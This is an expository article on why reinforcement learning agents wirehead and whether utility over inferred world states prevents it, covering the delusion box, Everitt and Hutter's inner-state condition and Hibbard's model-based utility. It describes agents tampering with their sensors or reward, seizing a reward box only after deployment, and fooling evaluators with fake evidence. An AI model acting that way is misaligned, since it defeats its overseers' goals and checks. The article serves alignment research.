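# Defining an Agent's Utility over Inferred States of the World Instead of Its Percepts

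## Background: agents, percepts and the delusion box

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called the agent learns to act so as to get as much numerical reward as it can. The reward reaches the agent as one more input, alongside the data from its cameras and other sensors. But its designers usually care about the state of the outside world. One family of proposals would address this mismatch by scoring the agent on the state of the world, as inferred by its own learned model, rather than on its inputs.

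Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the gap with a system meant to put food in a room. To signal success, its designers might point a camera at the room, or have a person press a button that delivers reward whenever food is there. This works well enough while the system is weak, because bringing food is the easiest way to earn reward. But a more capable system might make an object that looks very like a sandwich from where the camera and the person are, and so earn the same reward without providing any food. More elaborate sensors would make this harder, but Taylor et al. doubt that improving the sensors will keep working as systems become more capable.

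### Actions, percepts and hidden states

The usual formal model is a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and the environment returns a percept *e*ₜ, which is everything the agent's sensors deliver at that step. The percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*ₜ, typically a number between 0 and 1. The history *h* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept, given the history and the latest action.

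This definition has no variable for whether there is food in the room. That fact is part of the environment state, *s*, which is the condition of the world at one time step. Percepts usually reveal only part of the state. To reason about states, an agent needs an environment model, a learned description of how states change and how they produce percepts. With this model and a history, *h*, of everything it has done and perceived, the agent can compute a belief, *P*(*s* | *h*), which is the probability of each state given that history.

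The history must include the agent's actions as well as its percepts, because the same percept can support different beliefs depending on what the agent has done. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that food and no food are equally likely. According to its model, the camera shows food 95% of the time when food is there and 10% of the time when it is not. One image of food then raises the probability of food to 0.475/0.525, or about 0.90. Now suppose the agent had first taped a photograph of a sandwich over the lens. The camera would show food whether or not any was there, so the same image would be no evidence of food and the probability would stay at 0.5.

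Not every agent has beliefs of this kind. As Kim and Lee point out, most reinforcement learning in practice is model-free. The agent learns directly from experience which actions tend to bring reward and never builds a model of the environment. Such an agent has no inferred states to value, so a proposal to score agents on inferred states applies only to agents with models.

### Maximising expected reward

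A reinforcement learning agent, in the sense that matters here, picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adds up the rewards over the agent's lifetime. Kim and Lee let the agent run for ever and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

(1 − γ)(*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …)

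The role of the state is easier to see in the one-step version that Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use, where the agent takes a single action and receives a single reward. The value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *r*

with the sum running over all states and rewards. Here *B*(*s* | *a*) is the agent's probability that the action leads to state *s*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is its probability that state *s* yields reward *r*.

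So the state appears in the formula only as a way to calculate *r*. Two states that yield the same reward have the same value, whatever else is true in them, so a room with a sandwich scores no higher than a room with a convincing fake. The agent can know that the sandwich is fake and still prefer it, if the fake is easier to make.

Hutter included a reward in the percept because he expected that humans would eventually supply it and would want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. In the mathematics, however, the reward comes from the environment, which includes the person, the reward button and the wire between them.

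The limiting case of such an agent is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment. It treats every program *q* as a hypothesis and gives it a starting weight of 2^(−length of *q* in bits), so that shorter programs count for more. It discards programs whose output contradicts the history, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture of the rest. Because the reward is part of the percept, each program is a hypothesis about both where reward comes from and what the camera will show next. No computer could run AIXI. It is also separate from the world it acts on, with fixed channels for input and output, an assumption that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) singles out as unrealistic. Researchers still use AIXI as a model of what a very capable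 reward maximiser would do, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

### Wireheading

Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with whatever produces or delivers it, without doing the task. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the word to an experiment reported by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the machine version with a chess-playing agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one works out that it can modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward, regardless of what happens on the chessboard.

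*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this general type, includes a small grid world with one special tile. An agent that visits the tile can alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, the largest number the program can safely handle. The example illustrates that, for a reward maximiser, altering its sensors is the correct solution to the problem its designers set. Because the tile was put there to illustrate this, the demonstration is not evidence of how readily an agent would find such an opportunity in a world not designed to offer one.

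Demski and Garrabrant consider guarding the button better by building the source of reward into the agent as a sealed box, which might even punish attempts to modify it. They conclude that an agent that understands its situation and aims for a high output from the box still has a reason to take control of the box. They add that this behaviour may be very hard to anticipate, because the agent could act as intended throughout training and seize the button only after deployment.

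### The delusion box

The online entry *Delusion Box* credits the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau formalized this concern in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The agent's action has two parts, *a* = ⟨*d*, *a*′⟩. The part *a*′ is an ordinary action on the inner environment. The part *d* is a program that the box applies to the percept *e*′ from the inner environment, so the agent receives *d*(*e*′). Initially, *d* leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any function, including one that sets every reward to 1.

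The agent does not know in advance that its actions have this structure. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box. Ring and Orseau compare the value of two courses of action, which one can read as average reward per step. If the agent programs the box to give a constant reward of 1, it gets full reward wherever the box exists and at worst nothing where it does not:

value of using the box ≥ *P* · 1

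If it leaves the box alone, it earns some average reward *r̄*, below 1, in worlds that have a box. In worlds that have none, Ring and Orseau allow it the full reward:

value of not using the box ≤ *P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*) · 1

The first value must exceed the second once *P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*). An agent that earns half the maximum by doing its task will therefore switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and an agent that earns 0.9 of the maximum will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. Doing well at the task delays the switch, but as long as *r̄* is below 1, the agent will give up the task at some probability short of certainty. Because both bounds favour leaving the box alone, the agent may switch much earlier than these figures suggest.

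Whether the agent chooses the delusion box depends on how much it explores. In Hibbard's restatement, the agent can push *P* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring its environment, while Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough. This assumption is questionable for AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment, and Leike and Hutter (2015) judge in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that it does not explore enough. An AIXI-like agent could therefore stop exploring early and never learn that the box exists. But this would be luck, because nothing in its objective counts against using the box once the agent finds it.

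### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau give four agents access to the same delusion box. The agents differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh future utility.

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in the latest percept | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that pass a fixed test, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | A correct prediction of the next percept | Yes |
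| Knowledge-seeking | A history to which the agent had given low probability | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent is perhaps the most instructive, because it has no reward signal to corrupt. Its designers specify its goal as a test on percepts, and the box can produce percepts that pass. Each step of delay halves the utility, so the agent compares the shortest sequence of percepts that would pass with the number of steps the task really takes. If the task takes ten steps and three faked percepts would pass, the agent uses the box whenever *P* exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. Removing the reward signal evidently doesn't solve the problem if the goal is still a function of percepts.

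The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because the real world is complicated and causes prediction errors, while a box that always outputs the same thing causes none. Once the agent believes that its world more likely than not contains a box, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence and shuts out the real world.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. Its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the prior probability of the history, so it does best when its percepts rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Output from a program that the agent wrote itself cannot rule out any world that contains a box, since all such worlds would have produced the same output. ρ(*h*) therefore cannot fall below the combined weight of those worlds. Percepts from the inner environment can rule out the worlds that do not match it, which lowers ρ(*h*) towards the weight of the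 single true world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will keep observing the real world and suggest that it may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine.

There are reasons to discount that suggestion. Ring and Orseau state the result for an agent that already knows its environment, and only expect the learning version to behave similarly. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the argument also requires that the box cannot produce random percepts, because these are as surprising as anything in nature. Leike and Hutter report a related weakness, which is that in environments that involve chance, noise distracts this sort of agent from working out which environment it is in. They discuss a later variant that counts only the information a percept carries about which environment is the true one. But Hibbard complains that seeking knowledge is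 a very specific aim, and even the later variant has no special reason to put food in a room.

An agent that uses the box does not necessarily become idle and harmless. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent's use of the box to human drug use, but note that the agent needs to rewrite only the reward, so it can still reason and receive all its other information about the world. They also consider environments that can alter the agent's code. In one special case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" program that sets the box's output to zero. The agent then receives full reward exactly as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve itself.

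Ring and Orseau label most of their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the box, though they look formal, are not complete proofs. The weak point is the premise that the agent comes to believe in the box. The comparison of values after that is elementary, and it does not depend on how AIXI weights hypotheses, because Ring and Orseau allow the agent any prior beliefs about its environment.

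Hibbard responded to the delusion box by proposing to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the environment. The agent would still learn that model only from percepts, which raises the question of what changes when its objective refers to the state of the world instead of the percept.

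## What it means to value a state that is never observed

People often act for the sake of things they will never see. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but her donation still makes sense because she cares about the person's life and has good reason to think the money will save it. An agent with an environment model can choose similarly by predicting which states each action would lead to and comparing how good those states are, including states its sensors will never show.

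### Three kinds of objective

This agent differs from a reward maximiser in what its utility function takes as input. A percept utility assigns a number *u*(*e*) to each percept, and reward is the simplest case. Over a single step, the value of an action is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*e* | *a*) · *u*(*e*)

with the sum running over all percepts. In a wider version, which *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) uses, the input is the complete sequence of percepts. This allows goals such as seeing food three days in a row, but the agent's own actions are still not part of the input.

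A history utility assigns a number *U*(*h*) to a whole history, actions included. The value of a policy π is then

*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*h* | π) · *U*(*h*)

with the sum running over all histories. Finally, a state-based utility function assigns a number *u*(*s*) to each environment state. In their one-step setting, Everitt and Hutter define the value of an action under such a function as

*V*ᵤ(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *u*(*s*)

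where *B*(*s* | *a*) is again the agent's probability that the action leads to state *s*. Each state now counts for *u*(*s*) instead of its expected reward, and no reward appears anywhere. Everitt and Hutter find it easy to believe, for this reason, that such an agent does not wirehead, although they go on to show that the argument needs a further condition.

### A number for every history

It is tempting to think that a state-based utility function gives the agent access to something that a history utility leaves out. But the agent never has the state itself, only its history *h* and its belief *P*(*s* | *h*). Any state-based utility function therefore yields a number for each history, namely its posterior expectation:

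*U*ᵤ(*h*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *h*) · *u*(*s*)

This is the average utility of the states that the agent might be in, with the more probable states counting for more. Averaging again, over the histories that a policy might produce, gives back the expected utility of the state:

Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) · *U*ᵤ(*h*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | π) · *u*(*s*)

The step applies the law of total expectation. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use it to "type cast" a person's utility over state sequences into a utility over histories, so they can compare it with the utility the agent maximises.

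Every state-based utility function has an equivalent history utility, so state-based and percept utilities differ in how the value is determined. The designer of a percept utility decides in advance what an image of food is worth, while the designer of a state-based utility decides what food is worth and the agent uses its environment model to infer what the image implies about food, given its past actions.

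This matters even when nobody tampers with anything. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) describe an agent in a world of four squares, one of which is a recognisable goal. The other three look identical, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The probability that it is in the easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.45. After it tries again and still does not see the goal, the probability is 0.74. If being in that square were worth 1 and being anywhere else 0, the agent's expected utility would have more than doubled while its observations stayed the same.

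Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this way of scoring may seem strange, because the agent appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so they match the true probabilities of the states. The identity above also partly addresses the concern. Before the agent acts, its average forecast of its own later estimate equals its current estimate of what the action will do to the world, so it cannot expect to raise the estimate by an action that it knows will leave the world no better. But the identity only concerns the agent's own probabilities. Whether a high estimate goes with actual food depends on the model being right and on nothing corrupting the beliefs.

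### The sandwich and the photograph

Suppose the food-serving agent has two options. It can make a sandwich and serve it, which succeeds with probability 0.7, or print a photograph of a sandwich and put it in front of the camera, which always works. For simplicity, suppose the camera is accurate when there is no photograph in front of it. Three histories are then possible.

| History | Probability, given the action | Percept utility | Posterior expectation of state utility |
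|---|---|---|---|
| Serves, image shows food | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Serves, image shows no food | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prints, image shows food | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that values images of food assigns 0.7 to making a sandwich and 1 to printing a photograph of food, so it prints the photograph. An agent that values food itself assigns 0.7 to making the sandwich and 0 to printing the photograph, so it makes the sandwich. The two utilities disagree only about the history in which the agent prints the photograph and sees the same image that making the sandwich can produce.

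Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report offers a way to measure this disagreement. Its misalignment score is the average gap between the agent's utility and the person's type-cast utility, over the histories that the agent's behaviour actually produces. They prove that

value to the person ≥ agent's expected utility − misalignment

If we ignore a rescaling of both utilities, an agent with the percept utility has a misalignment of 0 as long as it serves sandwiches, and the bound is 0.7. Once it prints photographs, its misalignment is 1 and the bound drops to 0. The percept utility is therefore a perfect substitute for the real goal until the agent discovers the printer, and testing the agent before then would reveal no problem.

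The agent rejects the photograph because its belief takes its own action into account. If a separate evaluator does the scoring and sees the image but not the action, the agent again does better by printing it. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the agent sometimes prints photographs. It puts the probability of real food at some number *k* when it sees food in the image, and at 0 when it doesn't. Printing then always scores *k*, while serving scores *k* only 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7*k*, so printing scores higher for any *k* above 0. For instance, if the evaluator thinks that the agent prints half the time, *k* is 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, so printing scores 0.41 and serving averages 0.29. Suspicion lowers both scores in proportion, so their order doesn't change. The evaluator estimates the state sensibly, but from evidence that the agent controls and without knowing how the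 agent produced it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a similar situation in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI system trains on people's judgements of its behaviour. When people see only observations and not the underlying states, naive training favours policies that maximise how good the states look to them. The paper proves that a policy which maximises this appearance at the expense of the real objective must show at least one of two failures: deceptive inflation, in which it makes things look better than they are, and overjustification, in which it sacrifices real performance to make a better impression. The paper also finds that an adapted training process might sometimes avoid both.

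### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a human version of the photograph. He imagined a machine that would give anyone who entered it the most pleasant delusions, and asked whether we would go in. Everitt and Hutter observe that a reinforcement learning agent would enter, while an agent with a utility function over states would not. The example separates the beliefs an agent has when it chooses from those it will have afterwards. Everything might seem wonderful inside the machine, but the agent decides outside it, where it can foresee that its later impressions will be false. People who say they would refuse seem to reason the same way. A common reply in the later literature is that they may be attached to the life they already have. To test this, one can ask people to imagine that they are already in the machine and may leave. Anyone who would refuse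 both to enter and to leave is probably not putting contact with reality first. This complicates the use of Nozick's case as evidence about what people value, but it does not affect the comparison of the two agents, whose utility functions are given.

### Delusions are states too

An agent can have a utility function over states and still want to wirehead, because the photograph in front of the lens, the camera's memory chip and the reward counter in the agent's hardware are all part of the world. "The chip holds an image of a sandwich" is a fact about the state of the world, just as "there is a sandwich in the room" is. An agent that values the first fact has a state-based utility function and will still print the photograph.

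In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter give a condition that rules this out. They split each state into two parts, *s* = (*š*, *d*). The part *d* is a self-delusion function, which turns the reward that the evaluator issues into the reward that the agent receives. In their chess example, it represents the condition of the agent's sensors. The inner state *š* is everything else, including the position on the board. They call a utility function inner-state-based if replacing *d* never changes the utility:

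*u*(*š*, *d*) = *u*(*š*, *d*ᵢ) for all *š* and *d*

where *d*ᵢ is the function that leaves every reward as it was. Their Theorem 22 states that, for any utility function of this kind,

*V*ᵤ(*a*) = Σ *B*(*š* | *a*) · *u*(*š*)

with the sum running over inner states only. The proof is short. The value of the action is by definition the sum of *B*(*š*, *d* | *a*) · *u*(*š*, *d*) over all pairs of *š* and *d*. Because the utility is the same for every *d*, one can write it as *u*(*š*) and take it outside the sum over *d*. That leaves the sum of *B*(*š*, *d* | *a*) over all *d*, which is just *B*(*š* | *a*). Two actions with the same effects on the inner state therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensors, and the agent gains nothing by deluding itself.

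Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensors, but it also has no incentive to leave them alone. If serving a sandwich broke the camera, the agent would be indifferent to the damage. It would probably care in a longer task, because it would need the camera to serve the next sandwich, but the theorem covers only a single action.

The condition is also necessary, as Everitt and Hutter show with a counterexample, their Example 23. Let *u*′ be the function that generates the evaluator's reward, and define the agent's utility as

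*u*(*s*) = *d*(*u*′(*s*))

This is a function of the state, because *d* is part of the state, and it equals the reward the agent receives. It reaches its maximum whenever *d* turns every reward into 1, so an agent with this utility function seeks delusion for its own sake. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a state-based utility function does not guarantee that an agent will avoid wireheading.

In practice, a learned or hand-written utility function may depend slightly on the sensors. By Theorem 25, if changing *d* changes the utility by at most ε, then each action's value is within ε of what it would be if utility depended only on the inner state. The error in comparing two actions can therefore be as large as 2ε. The sandwich beats the photograph by 0.7, so the agent will choose the sandwich as long as ε is below 0.35. When the honest option has only a small advantage, a much smaller dependence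 on the sensors could change the choice.

Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest how to build utility functions that satisfy the approximate condition. If the agent represents the state as a long string of bits, one can apply the same small function to every stretch of *k* bits and add up the results. A delusion that occupies a small part of the string then has little influence on the total. They say this requires that the representation have roughly the same spatial structure as the world, that the delusion take up little of the representation, and that the person care about all parts of the world about equally. A goal such as having many happy people in many places might meet the last requirement, but a goal about food in one room does not, because a small part of the string matters far more than the rest.

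### AIXI with other utility functions

These definitions assume that the agent already has a set of states. AIXI has only programs that might be generating its percepts, so several authors have asked what could replace reward in its objective. Anja's LessWrong post *universal agents and utility functions* replaced the sum of rewards with a utility for every possible history. Alex Mennen objected in a later post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), that such a function still takes as input only what the agent can see. Because the input includes the agent's actions, the function could penalize actions that look like wireheading, but the list of penalized actions would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw in it.

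Mennen proposed to define the utility on programs. Everything that happens depends on the program *q* that generates the world and on the agent's actions, so the utility function can take both as input, as *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ), with *m* the number of steps in the agent's lifetime. To fit this into AIXI, Mennen writes out the weighted mixture as a sum over programs, moves the total reward inside the sum, and then replaces it with *U*. For a given run of actions and percepts, the resulting score is

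Σ 2^(−length of *q*) · *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ)

with the sum running over every program whose output matches the percepts. *U* has to work out everything that happens when the agent takes those actions in that program, and then judge how desirable it is. This includes events inside the program that never reach the agent's sensors.

By the identity above, this agent is also equivalent to one with a history utility, which assigns each history the weighted average of *U* over the programs consistent with it. A history utility can therefore express the right goal, and Mennen's objection is really that it is hard to write one by hand. The designer must foresee what every combination of actions and percepts implies about the world, whereas in Mennen's version the programs determine this.

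Mennen's conclusion that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading" with this formula is too strong, because *U* can be the total reward in the program's output, which makes the formula the same as AIXI's. The conclusion holds only if *U* meets something like the inner-state condition. This condition is hard to meet because the designer must write a function that recognises food inside every program that might generate the world, however that program is written.

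In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a version of AIXI that maximises any continuous utility function over finite and infinite histories, and show that an optimal policy always exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if what happens very late in a history barely affects its utility. They illustrate the need for this condition with an agent that can collect a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* by acting at step *t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but never acting earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Mennen's post has nearly the same example and imposes a similar condition.

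Most of Wyeth and Hutter's paper concerns a different complication. Some of AIXI's programs eventually stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, which requires assigning a utility to each history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one can also interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next, and then evaluate each policy by the worst case compatible with the known probabilities. They prove that this pessimistic rule gives AIXI's usual value when the possible rewards are non-negative and include zero. They also prove that if a computer can approximate the utility function and the history probabilities from below, it can also approximate the pessimistic value from below.

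The utility function in these results takes actions and percepts as input, not hidden states, so a goal about food must first be converted into a number for each history. The theorems neither supply this conversion nor guarantee that its result is continuous. Suppose utility depends only on whether a sealed box contained food on the first day, and a decisive clue might turn up at any later step. If none has arrived after a million steps, the posterior expectation may still be around one half, and the next percept could move it to 0 or 1. Late percepts then matter as much as early ones, which continuity rules out, so the proof that an optimal policy exists no longer applies.

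### When percepts cannot settle the value

The sealed box at least leaves room for a clue. A harder problem arises when two models predict exactly the same percepts for every course of action and disagree about what happens out of sight. Suppose the agent can push food through a one-way hatch into a cupboard that nobody will ever open. According to one model, the food stays in the cupboard. According to the other, it vanishes as soon as the hatch closes. By Bayes' rule, the agent's relative confidence in the two models after a history *h* is

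*P*(*M*₁ | *h*) / *P*(*M*₂ | *h*) = [*P*(*M*₁) / *P*(*M*₂)] · [*P*(*h* | *M*₁) / *P*(*h* | *M*₂)]

The last factor is always 1 because both models assign the same probability to any given history. The agent's relative confidence in the two models therefore never changes, however long it observes the world.

Under Mennen's weighting, this starting point depends on the lengths of programs. If the program in which the food stays is three bits shorter than the other, it has eight times the weight, and food in the cupboard is worth 8/9 as much as food on the table. If it is three bits longer, the food is worth only 1/9 as much. Which program is shorter can depend on the programming language the designers choose for the hypotheses. The agent's willingness to fill the cupboard therefore depends on this choice, which no evidence can correct, even when its utility function stays the same.

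A problem like the vanishing food can arise even when a sensible prior gives exotic hypotheses very little weight. If the real world is too complicated for any of the agent's models to simulate fully, the agent has to rely on approximations. Learning favours the approximations that predict percepts well, whether or not they are accurate about the unobserved things that the utility function refers to.

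Kosoy gives a small example of the problem in which the agent can never learn which of its two actions, *a*₊ and *a*₋, is better, because there is only one possible observation. One action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. If the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely, every policy has the same expected reward of 1/2 per step. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that *a*₊ is the good action, it will choose *a*₊ forever. If that hypothesis is false, the agent will get a reward of 0 at every step after the first and never find out.

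The same example shows a limit of the posterior-expectation identity. Bayesian regret is how much an agent loses, averaged over its prior, compared with an agent that knows the true environment from the start. With equal probabilities and a discount factor of 0.9, the ignorant agent expects a discounted total of 5 and the informed agent gets 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. Replacing the hidden reward with its posterior expectation, which is 1/2 at every step, leaves the ignorant agent's total at 5 but lowers the informed agent's total to 5 as well, because its reward is now calculated as if it did not know the truth. The regret falls to zero although the agent has learned nothing. The identity therefore preserves expected utility, but the regret calculated from it no longer indicates whether the agent could learn to do better.

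### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

Kosoy excludes values that no experience could bear on. In her setting, the agent does not perceive its reward directly, but some experiment, possibly a burdensome one, can estimate it at any given moment. She replaces abstract state labels with "instrumental states", each consisting of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Two situations that no experiment could tell apart are therefore the same state, so the cupboard with food and the cupboard without it cannot have different rewards.

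An instrumental reward function is a continuous function of the instrumental state that respects mixtures, so the reward of a fifty-fifty lottery between two states is the average of their rewards. Kosoy also defines it in terms of experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for the history it produces, and the reward is the expected score. She proves in Theorem 1 that the two definitions are equivalent. Every such reward function therefore has an experiment whose score is an unbiased estimate of the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

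Observing a state may destroy it. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and controls a metal-shaping machine inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also makes the machine move chaotically and ruin the metal's shape. To make and keep paperclips, the agent has to leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it must mostly value paperclips it cannot see.

Her main result, Theorem 2, shows that an agent can learn to do well under these conditions, in a restricted setting. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent observes which state it is in, but it does not know how its actions change the state. The reward depends on those unknown dynamics. Kosoy's illustration is a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see which balls are gold but does not know which metal is heavier until it tests one. For this setting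 she proves that there are policies whose Bayesian regret per step, *R*(γ), satisfies

lim sup *R*(γ) / ∛[(τ + *t*)(*D*₁ + 1)(*D*₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))] ≤ *C*

as the discount factor γ approaches 1, where *C* is a constant. Here *t* is the longest expected duration of the experiment, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are. The quantity τ measures how much the agent's starting state can affect its long-run total, and the bound is informative only if τ is finite, which excludes irreversible mistakes. The regret then shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient, but slowly. The part of the bound that depends on γ falls only from about 0.36 at γ = 0.99 to about 0.10 at γ = 0.9999. When the agent can perceive its reward, the corresponding bound involves a square root, which shrinks faster.

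Kosoy's restriction has its own drawback when the agent can be destroyed. She considers a bodyguard robot that could save a person by blocking bullets with its body. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on what happens to the person afterwards, when the robot will observe nothing. If destruction means receiving the same blank observation forever, all the futures in which the robot is gone are a single instrumental state with a single reward, whether the person lives or dies. Allowing rewards that no observation could reveal restores the difference but removes the guarantee of learning. Kosoy thinks an outside adviser who knows which actions are dangerous might help recover a guarantee, but leaves the proof to future work.

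## Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard proposed that artificial agents should learn a model of the environment and then compute utility from the model's internal states. He based the idea on his own thinking. His dogs' happiness is one of his motives, and when they were out of sight he judged it from his mental model of the house. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them he believed they were resting. He also noticed that watching a film changes his beliefs about a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

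Mennen's version of AIXI, described above, has much the same aim, but it needs a utility function that can recognise food in every program that might generate the world. Hibbard's agent chooses one model at a time, so its designers only need a way to find food in whichever model it chooses, though this is still difficult.

### Computing utility in two steps

The agent's candidate models are programs that can make random choices. One common kind is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, sometimes with an element of chance. Given a history *h*, the agent first selects the most probable model:

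λ(*h*) = argmax *P*(*h* | *q*) · ρ(*q*)

where the maximum runs over all models *q*. Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* produces the observations in *h* in response to the agent's actions, and ρ(*q*) is the model's prior probability, 2^(−length of *q* in bits).

A longer model is therefore preferred only if it fits the data better by enough to offset its extra length. Hibbard gives the example of a model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. It assigns the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair-coin model assigns them 0.125, so it is preferred if its program is even one bit shorter. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1, the biased model fits better by a factor of about 2²⁸, so it is preferred even if its program is 27 bits longer.

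In the second step, the agent computes utility from the selected model *q* = λ(*h*). Because the model makes random choices, many different sequences of internal states could have produced the same history. If *z* stands for one such sequence, the utility of the history is

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*(*h*, *z*)

with the sum running over all *z*. This is the posterior expectation from the previous section, computed within a single model. The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected total of these utilities, with later ones counting for less.

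Hibbard's Proposition 1 is that a computer can calculate *u*(*h*) in a finite number of steps if the search for a model finishes, perhaps with only an approximately best one, and the procedure that matches the designers' goal to the model always halts. The proof is that such a model has finitely many internal states to sum over. However, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the resources needed to find the best model grow exponentially with the length of the history.

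### The training period

An agent that has just been switched on does not yet have a model good enough to compute utility from. Hibbard therefore gives it a training utility function, which rewards it for learning about the environment until time step *M*. The agent then switches to its model-based "mature" utility function. The designers can choose *M* from experience with similar environments, or the agent can set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become. In most real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, so Hibbard suggests mixing the two functions or alternating between them.

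The arguments below apply only to the mature utility function. During training, the agent may well tamper with its own sensors, and in Hibbard's examples it has to do so to learn what tampering does.

How the designers write the mature function depends on what they know in advance. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can supply the model themselves and define utility on its variables. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible. He adds that other kinds of utility function have much the same problem, since a reward signal is useful only if the designers know that it accurately reflects what the agent should do. The physical world is between these extremes. Designers know that it contains people, buildings and pollutants, but not how a learned model will represent them. They can write a specification, such as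 a description or a set of images, that the agent later matches against its model.

### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example has three environment variables, here called *x*, *y* and *w*, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

*x*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ xor *w*ₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise

*y*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁

*w*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁

The xor of two variables is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The agent has two sensors, which show *x* and *w*. It never sees *y* directly. Barring one of the 1% flips, the variables either stay at 0 or go round a cycle of seven states:

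| Step | *x* (seen) | *y* (not seen) | *w* (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At each step the agent makes a guess, *g*, and can also flip a switch, a simple delusion box, that replaces both sensor readings with values it chooses. The agent's actions do not affect *x*, *y* or *w*. The agent's designers specify its mature utility as 1 when the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

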